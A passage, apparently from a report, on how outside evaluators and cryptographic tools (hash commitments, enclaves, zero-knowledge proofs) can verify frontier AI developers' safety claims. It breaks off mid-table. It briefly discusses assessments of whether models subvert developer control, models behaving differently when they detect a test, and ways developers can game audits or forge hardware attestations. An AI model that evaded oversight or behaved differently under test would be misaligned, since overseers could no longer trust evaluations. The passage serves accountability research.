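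The second example shows why a reviewer needs the private version. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

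The public sentence was consistent with that figure, but it would also have been true of a factor of 1.1. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, as the company had said, but that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader with only the public report could not have made that objection with much confidence.

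For October, METR itself estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR had much more information than the public and was still very unsure, which a reader should remember when a developer reports a similar quantity without a range.

A METR review doesn't always involve this much access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, using only the report's internal version. The reviewers could check whether the reasoning made sense, but not whether the figures matched the company's records. Anthropic also had the right to veto their review, although it made no redactions.

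### What the developer can remove

Anthropic used its redaction rights much more heavily on METR's larger study. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

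Both the reason and the complaint seem fair. Readers can learn something from METR's conclusions, but they have to trust METR's judgement instead of following the argument. METR reduced this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If an evaluator can't say that something is missing, readers can't tell how much of the report they have to take on trust.

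METR (2026) judges a developer's redactions by four criteria: what they cover, whether the stated reasons are convincing, whether they strike a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they are material. Materiality matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on the report, because removing the one test that went badly could reverse the conclusion, while removing a secret training method may not affect it.

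A developer can also keep itself out of a report entirely. In the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a company that had not yet approved the use of its non-public information could leave without readers being told. METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Suppose an evaluator lets companies withdraw before publication. It examines 100 companies and finds a serious problem at 30, and 20 of those 30 withdraw. Readers see 80 assessments, 10 of which report a problem, so the apparent rate is 12.5% instead of 30%, even though every published assessment is accurate. Anyone judging the evaluator's report should therefore ask how many assessments it began, as well as how many it published.

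Delays are easier to justify. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, which protects users while a flaw remains unfixed. The judge should ask how long the delay lasted and whether the report describes the model before or after the repair.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

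In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organizations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator | What it assesses | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
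| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by reinforcement learning (training through rewards) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published before the work begins, gives most of the information needed to judge the evaluation. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI can request redactions, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted version.

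A more serious restriction is that Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks may arise while companies use models internally, long before release. A favourable public report from Transluce would therefore leave out some of the systems that matter most, and anyone judging the report who can ask the committee for the full version should do so.

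Transluce also states that its access is not "employee-like". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, similarly noted that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

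Who chooses the interviewees affects whether an evaluator is likely to find a hidden problem. Suppose 5% of employees know about one. An evaluator that interviews 15 employees chosen at random has a 54% chance of meeting at least one who knows (1 − 0.95¹⁵). If the company draws up the list, it can reduce that chance to zero by leaving those employees out, even if nobody lies.

Information from employees is also hard to publish. Apollo can use what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

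### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) listed four things to examine: whether training encourages models to subvert control, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training".

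OpenAI disputes this. Its head of research, Mark Chen, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence the decision while talks continued. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale sided with Apollo and that its researchers thought the limits might prevent any definitive result.

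The published terms don't settle who is right. OpenAI had promised Apollo "selected" models, training data and monitoring records for the first stage, and "selected" could cover a little or a lot. Chen's reference to "initial" access also suggests OpenAI might widen it later. And Apollo may be using publicity to bargain, as Chen implied.

But if Meinke's description is accurate and the access doesn't change, Apollo could at best test the claim about training, and only for part of one model, and could say almost nothing about internal use. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. A judge should at least treat "not assessed" as an absence of evidence rather than a pass.

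The complaint does make Apollo more credible, because an evaluator that cared mainly about staying on good terms with OpenAI would probably have kept quiet.

### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026. They would have access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

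In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko put the plan to two critics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thought that reserving any right to redact was already a defeat for safety. He argued that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents are no more useful to them than none. But he worried that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff would struggle to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

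These demands conflict, because auditors who talk to staff every day will get to know them. Rotating the auditors and having a second team repeat part of their work would reduce the danger without giving up the interviews.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator under the plan was Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty, although it said when announcing the arrangement that this was not how it should work. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters investigation that found a gap between public promises and private negotiations. Two people who knew about the talks said that, until at least 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish.

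Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. For firms that are still getting to know its models, Anthropic reserves the right to check reports and approve them before publication. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports, and said evaluators were free to tell readers about any large cuts. Someone judging two reports on Anthropic's models therefore can't assume they appeared under the same rules, and should ask each evaluator for the publication clause in its contract.

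The negotiators also discussed banning evaluators from working at two companies at once. That would protect trade secrets but make it harder to catch a lazy evaluator by comparing its notes on two developers. It would also reduce the supply of experienced evaluators, since METR has worked at both companies.

### The pledge to hire auditors

On 3 December 2026 the White House published commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

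Unlike California's disclosure law, the pledge is voluntary, and it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep it by signing a contract on 31 December with the most lenient firm it could find. Knowing that a company has "hired an external auditor" should therefore barely change a judge's mind. The contract would be much more informative, particularly if it gave the auditor AAL-2 access and prevented the company from blocking the report.

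The pledge could still be useful. A company that has promised to hire an auditor will find it harder to explain why it has no audit to show a year later, and six contracts would let regulators compare terms. It is less clear whether the supply of competent auditors can grow that quickly.

### Whether developers act on the findings

Even a thorough report does little good if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study from November 2026, looked for public evidence of what companies did after such reports. Its four researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings in them.

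| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about a named model or developer that might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with no specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 (86%) |

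The researchers counted a response only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Just 25 of the 179 findings passed this test. The researchers also found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The study doesn't show that companies ignored the other 154 findings. Its result would have been the same if they had repaired all 179 problems but credited the evaluator for only 25. A company may keep quiet about a repair because the details would help attackers or because an admission might be used against it in court. It may also have replaced the model or had good reasons to reject the finding.

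But a company's silence about a known problem is some evidence that it hasn't fixed it, because companies usually benefit from announcing repairs. The more often companies announce their repairs, the stronger this evidence is. Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a company fixed a problem. If companies announce 30% of their repairs, silence lowers that chance only to 41%. If they announce 90%, silence lowers it to 9%.

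The judge can find out more by sending the company the finding and asking what it changed, when, and who can confirm it. The evaluator should then test the repaired model with the original attack and new ones. Casper, Singh and their two co-authors at the Belfer Center recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying repairs, such as those in aviation and medicine. A regulator could start by requiring the company to answer every significant finding in writing within a fixed period, even if only to say that it disagrees.

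## Using cryptographic and hardware proof of what was run

Outside evaluators often see evidence that a developer won't let them publish, so readers have to take the evaluators' word for it. Cryptography and special hardware can replace some of this trust with a check. A developer can use them to prove that it wrote a document by a certain date, or that a model got a certain score on a test, without revealing the document or the model. Brundage and colleagues' highest assurance level depends partly on tools like these.

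### Fixing a document in advance with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its string, or to find two files with the same string.

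A developer can therefore publish a document's hash now and the document later, which is called a hash commitment. Suppose a developer decides that a score above 40% on a certain test would be dangerous, but doesn't want to announce this limit yet. It writes "Our limit is 40%" and publishes the hash of that sentence. After the test it publishes the sentence, and anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the published hash. If the model scored 43%, the developer can't pretend that the limit was always 45%, because "Our limit is 45%" has a different hash.

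A reader who guessed the wording could find the limit early by hashing the sentence with every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and looking for a match. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random string to the sentence before hashing, and reveals both together.

A dishonest developer could publish 101 hashes, one for each possible limit, and later reveal only the convenient one. Computing them all takes a few seconds. The judge should ask how many hashes the developer has published and insist on seeing the document behind each one. The judge should also save a dated copy of the hashes, because the developer could replace the ones on its website.

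Judges can make commitments too. A judge who plants flaws in a model could give the developer a hash of the list of flaws before testing starts, to prove afterwards that nobody changed the list to suit the result.

### Anthropic's hashes for undisclosed vulnerabilities

Anthropic has used hash commitments in public since April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have been irresponsible. Instead, they published 15 hashes of reports and working attacks, and promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. They also warned that a hash proves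 nothing about what is in a file, which "could be empty".

Anthropic later set up a public ledger, which contained 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026. By then, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for 629. Once a flaw's disclosure period ends, readers can download its file and check it against the hash. The file includes Claude's severity rating, so Anthropic can't quietly change that rating afterwards.

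According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash, and withdrawn entries stay visible. This makes it harder to publish many hashes and hide the embarrassing ones. But counting hashes does not give the number of flaws. In November Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, largely because many of the findings it had reported were duplicates. The ledger's "date committed" also needs care because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash.

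A commitment is useful only if the developer eventually opens it. About three weeks after the ledger appeared, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* identified ten findings that were still secret after Anthropic's 90-day deadline. Anthropic's policy allows extensions, so this was not necessarily a breach, and the company has since revealed many more findings. Garrity also found several flaws that seemed to have been patched before Anthropic reported them, so someone else may have found them first.

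The hashes show when Anthropic had a file. The evidence that the flaws are real comes from outside security firms, which by Anthropic's count reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94%, and from maintainers, who presumably accept that a flaw exists when they patch it.

### Hardware that attests what it ran

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer that even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When it starts, the hardware hashes the software inside it and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check this signed statement, called an attestation, with a public key from the hardware's vendor.

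*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to solve a common problem in which a developer won't share its model and an auditor won't share its test questions.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the code that will run them.
2. If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer sends it to a separate enclave that makes a compressed copy. That enclave publishes an attestation linking the hash of the original to the hash of the copy.
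3. A fresh enclave starts and attests which software it is running. The developer and the auditor each check this, then upload the model and the test in encrypted form. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result. It publishes an attestation in a public log, tying the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
5. When the model goes into use, it runs in another enclave, which stops if the model's hash doesn't match the log. Each reply to a user comes with an attestation that links it to the user's prompt, the model and the audit result.

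Without the last step, a developer could have a safe model audited and then sell a different one. But this step protects only users whose conversations run in an enclave.

The compressed copy is a weak point because it may perform worse than the full model. In a prototype using the small, 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, the compressed copy scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, while an uncompressed copy run with slightly different settings scored 58.9%. A similar drop on a test for dangerous capabilities would make the compressed copy look safer than the model people use, so the judge should ask for a test of the full version.

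The paper reports that running the model in the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as running it on ordinary processors (CPUs) and 21.7 times as much as running it on GPUs, the chips that usually run AI models. But its own prices show that running the model on CPUs without the enclave already costs 21.7 times as much as running it on GPUs.

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
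| CPU with enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| CPU without enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU without enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

Running the model in the enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. The hacking test in the earlier example, which used 2 billion tokens, would cost $116,000 instead of $2,400 and take a single machine 34 years. Schnabl and colleagues expected that enclaves on GPUs could reduce the cost to about five times that of an ordinary GPU, or $12,000 for the same test, which a large developer could easily afford. They noted that the GPU enclaves available in 2025 could not span several GPUs, which larger models require.

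### What it costs to forge an attestation

Someone who can defeat the hardware can forge proof of a test that never took place. Earlier research had put the equipment for one kind of physical attack at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that the equipment could cost less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, and that the attack worked on recent Intel and AMD server processors. They also ran AI software with no enclave protection while passing the checks meant to prove it was protected.

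Other attacks used even cheaper equipment. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, announced one that used a device costing less than 50 euros. SecurityWeek, a security news site, reported that the year before, the same researchers had disclosed an attack using $10 of equipment.

A forger needs expertise and access to the machine as well as equipment. Intel points out that such attacks assume direct physical access, which chip makers generally don't promise to protect against. The need for physical access may reassure a customer worried about distant hackers, but it is much less reassuring when the suspected forger is a developer with its own data centre. Later forgeries would also take much less effort than the first.

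A judge should therefore give little weight to an attestation from a machine controlled by a developer with a strong reason to cheat. Running the enclave in an outside company's data centre is better, because the developer would then need an accomplice there. The Wirecard forgers would likewise have needed an accomplice if the auditor had always asked the banks directly. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of enclaves have started to verify where the hardware is.

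Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware. If a judge required all the attestations to agree, a forger would have to defeat every vendor's hardware. But a thief could steal the model or the test questions by breaking any one vendor's hardware.

### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, Ann has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to Bob, who is colour-blind. She wants to prove that the colours differ without telling him which ball is which. Bob puts the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Ann whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore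 convince Bob that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

A developer can use a cryptographic proof to show that its secret model gave a certain answer to a certain question. It first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, so that it can't switch models later. Software then converts the model's calculation into a long series of additions and multiplications, and the verifier's computer checks the result at a few points. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira et al., 2025) describes how an auditor could use such proofs throughout a model's development.

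Because the proof relies on mathematics, the judge doesn't have to trust a chip maker, and physical attacks on enclaves don't help a forger. The drawback is the computing power the proof takes. The table gives some reported times, from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) for the first and third rows, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) for the second and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) for the last.

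| Proof system | Size of model (weights) | What it proves | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | A run on 2,048 tokens | Under 15 minutes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One run | 388 seconds |
| zkPyTorch | 8 billion | One token | 150 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | A 512-token check, as part of a proof about training | 131 seconds |

The last figure excludes the time needed to commit to the weights, which would be roughly another half hour for a model of that size. Checking a proof is much faster, taking 2.36 seconds for the 7-billion-weight model.

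All these models are small by the standards of 2026. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) calls such proofs infeasible for live conversations with a 70-billion-weight model, because they often multiply computation by 1,000 to 10,000. *zkComposer* (July 2026) still describes proving as requiring substantially more computation than running the model. It also reports that using more than 16 processor threads did not speed up the proof, because memory access had become the bottleneck. Producing such a proof for a long hacking test on a frontier model is therefore probably impractical for now.

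Proving short tests on smaller models is feasible, especially if the judge asks for only a sample of the proofs. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 answers would take one machine more than ten days. Instead, the developer could commit to all 1,000 answers, let the judge pick 100 at random, and prove only those, which would take 25 hours. If the developer had invented 20 of the answers, the sample would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. Scaramuzza and colleagues see full proofs as best suited to occasional audits, and note that checking a sample gives a weaker, statistical guarantee but takes much less computation.

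### When the developer has seen the test

A valid proof can still mislead. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies schemes in which a developer uses zero-knowledge proofs to certify that a secret model is accurate or fair. The proofs cover a particular set of test data, but people rely on the certificate to predict how the model will behave on new data.

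One example is an insurance company that saves money by denying claims. If it knows the auditor's test cases before it commits to a model, it can choose training data that teach the model to decide those cases correctly and deny most other claims. The company then follows the correct training procedure on these data, so a proof that it did so wouldn't reveal that the data were chosen to fool the auditor.

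In one experiment, a model scored above 99% on the audit data and below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Another model looked almost perfectly fair in the audit but was almost as unfair as possible afterwards. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reliably reveal the manipulation. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, in some cases because the papers didn't specify when the developer would see the test.

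Most of the experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler models, on data about things such as income and credit. The results for neural networks are preliminary, and none of the experiments included large language models. But the same trick could work on a danger test, where the developer wants its model to fail.

The proposed fix is to change the order so that the developer commits to its model first, the auditor then draws fresh test data, and the developer proves the result only after that. The auditor can't reuse the data if the developer has learned much about it.

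The auditor also needs enough questions. Suppose it wants to certify models that make errors at most 5% of the time, and allows enough leeway for bad luck that a model with a true error rate of 5% fails no more than one time in 1,000. The table uses Luck and colleagues' formula to show how high a model's true error rate could be while still giving it more than a one in 1,000 chance of passing.

| Fresh questions | Highest error rate that passes the test | True error rate could be as high as |
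|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 9% |
| 40,000 | 6% | 7% |

The formula is conservative, so a more exact calculation would require somewhat fewer questions. Even so, an auditor seems unlikely to write thousands of new questions about biological weapons for every model. Anthropic's private set, mentioned earlier, had 33 questions.

The repair also depends on the auditor's questions resembling real use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, drawing fresh questions won't help. The repair also doesn't readily extend to certificates about how a developer trained its model, because the developer chooses the training data.

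### What a valid proof leaves open

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Trusted hardware can prove that the report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. Similarly, a judge who receives a valid proof about a safety test still has to ask what the developer could have arranged beforehand.

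| Tool | What it proves | Easiest remaining fake |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The document existed, unchanged, when the hash became public | Commit to many documents and reveal the convenient one |
| Trusted execution environment | This code ran on this model and these questions and gave this result, if the hardware is sound | Attest to a weak test |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model gave this result on these inputs | Prove the result of a weak test |

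Attestation does not make a null result from a weak test better evidence. It may even make the result more harmful, because readers may take the cryptography as a sign of quality. The judge should read the test code and questions, or have an independent expert do so, before looking at the attestation.

A matching hash of the weights shows only that the weights are the same. A developer could still deploy the audited model with different instructions, better tools or a weaker filter, any of which might make it more dangerous. The judge should ask which of these the attestation covers, and whether every user gets the attested version.

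An attestation doesn't stop selective reporting, because a lucky run gets a genuine attestation too. To prevent this, the judge can issue a numbered permit for each run and configure the enclave to start only with one. The developer then has to account for every permit, including those for runs it says crashed.

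## Weighing costly conduct, admissions and legal liability

Cryptography can prove what a test found, but not whether the developer would act on a bad result. One way to judge that is to look at what the developer does when safety requires it to give something up, such as sales, a good reputation or control over what its staff say.

Conduct like this is evidence that a developer is willing to pay for safety, which is different from being competent at it. A company that delays a release by a month loses the same sales whether or not its engineers know how to fix the fault that prompted the delay. Spence's condition, that a signal must cost more for those who lack the quality it signals, may therefore hold for willingness but not for competence.

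### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. The report is mostly about governments that might misread each other, but one of its three case studies covers companies that release language models. The last column of the table adds the easiest way out for a developer.

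| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | One of CSET's AI examples | Easiest way to avoid the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public promise | Promising to test models | Word the promise vaguely, or withdraw it |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building test facilities | Buy something it needed anyway |
| Installment costs | Bit by bit, in the future | Accounting for how data centres use their chips | Stop when people lose interest |
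| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn some back | Investing in more interpretable models | Relabel ordinary product research |

Costs that a developer can reduce are probably the most informative about its competence. A developer that spends money on an interpretable model recovers some of it only if it can use the model to find faults sooner.

The company case study covers the system card OpenAI published with GPT-4 and Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its chatbot, Claude. The card suggested that OpenAI took safety seriously, and the delay suggested that Anthropic was willing to hold back a product. Neither is much evidence of whether the company could make a dangerous model safe.

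Before he led the paper proposing audit levels, Miles Brundage called for a research programme on such signals. His *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* argued that developers who can't tell whether their rivals are being careful will cut corners to keep up. By "benign" he meant that outsiders could be confident that the developer won't cause a catastrophe or let others cause one, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that it isn't planning to harm anyone. However, the evidence may expose trade secrets or weaken security.

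Brundage proposed working out what information is needed, tracking computing power so that nobody can hide a large project, borrowing methods from arms control, and running public trials. He modeled the trials on an experiment in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. He noted that no company's testing had come close to his standard, and that meeting it might require some developers to give up more flexibility than they were willing to.

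### Computing power pledged to safety

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got close to that much (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity. OpenAI disbanded the team, then about 25 people, in May 2024. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

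One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. OpenAI later told US senators that the pledge covered "a multi-year period", and on the most generous reading the company has until July 2027 to keep it. The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year after that, 5% of the 2023 amount would be about 0.6% of what it had in July 2026.

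OpenAI therefore risked little by making the promise, because no outsider could show before 2027 that it had been broken. A judge should ask for a fixed amount each quarter, with written confirmation from the head of the safety team.

A record of past spending is better evidence than a promise because usage logs should exist to support it. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how it divides its computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. Until they do, readers have to trust Anthropic's definition of safety work and assume that the week was typical.

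Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure total effort, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A low share therefore doesn't prove neglect, and a developer that doesn't know how to do safety research could spend 20% of its computing power on useless experiments. To assess competence, the judge should ask what the research led to, such as exposing a fault or stopping a release.

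### Delayed releases and promises to slow down

Any developer can delay a release, and the delay costs nothing if the model wasn't ready. Anyone judging the delay should ask when the model could have gone on sale, who was waiting to buy it, and what the company did in the meantime.

Promises to slow down are even easier to make. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026, even if it meant less growth. Later that month, six companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). These promises constrain a company only if breaking them has consequences. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar point about the companies' plans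 for outside testing, arguing that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other measures, such as a duty to fix what the testers find.

A company can also change its own promises. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, in February 2026 under competitive pressure.

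Two months later, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview and started a project to help defenders patch the flaws the model had found. A developer without safety competence could have withheld the same model and lost the same sales, but it would have had more trouble reporting thousands of flaws to the right people and keeping the details secret until patches were available. This work is evidence that Anthropic can disclose flaws competently, but not that it can control the model.

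### Warnings that advertise a model

The main objection to treating a withheld model as evidence of good intentions is that a company announcing the decision also tells customers, investors and rivals how powerful the model is. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing".

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from that episode and models a race between two laboratories, one of which finds proof of a danger and decides whether to publish a warning. A warning helps defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests to the rival that the sender is ahead, because advanced projects find such dangers more often. The rival may then speed up its own research, which hurts an advanced laboratory more because it has a valuable lead to lose.

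Suppose that 60% of the laboratories that find such a danger are advanced, and that the rival gains by speeding up only if there is more than a 40% chance that the sender is advanced. Publishing a warning is worth 1 to the sender, mostly because it makes an accident less likely. If the rival speeds up, an advanced sender loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. Preparing the warning reduces the sender's payoff by between 0 and 5, depending on the case. The table shows the predictions from Ding's formulas, with and without a subsidy that doubles the value of warning.

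| | Warning worth 1 | Warning worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that publish the danger they found | 6% | 11% |
| Less advanced laboratories that do | 13% | 26% |
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 36% | 71% |
| Warnings that come from an advanced laboratory | 40% | 40% |

The subsidy doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. A regulator that only counted the warnings and checked that they were true would miss this.

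In the model, advanced laboratories are the most likely to find a danger and the least likely to publish it, so judges have reason not to be reassured when a leading laboratory publishes no warnings.

Ding finds that a laboratory's voluntary warnings reduce the risk on balance if its only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would also hurt itself, even though some of the warnings speed up the rival. Large outside rewards can remove that guarantee.

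In Ding's model everyone believes the warning, because the evidence is verified. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper, examines a case in which rivals may not believe it. Two laboratories each have a private warning system, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. A rival that receives a warning may suspect that the sender has exaggerated the danger to slow it down. Both laboratories also fear losing their place in the race, so they wait for a higher level of risk than they should before acting. Even a compelling warning may therefore fail to make them act together. A sender that discloses only its most alarming evidence can make matters worse, because the rival learns to distrust what it is shown. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

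Trust also affects the race. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes another model, *Racing to Ruin*, in *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026). With moderate trust, two firms may both stop at once or both race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Clark concludes that any slowdown would need ways to verify what companies say about their work.

### Admissions against interest

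Most of these objections don't apply to an admission that is specific, embarrassing and easy for someone else to check. Rivals have little reason to suspect a developer of exaggerating a failure, since doing so would only embarrass the developer more. Courts similarly give extra weight to statements against the speaker's own interests.

Some alarming admissions are not embarrassing, as the table shows. The second example is from the Claude 4 system card, which the technology blogger Gruber (2025) quotes. The third is from the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026.

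| Admission | What it advertises | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
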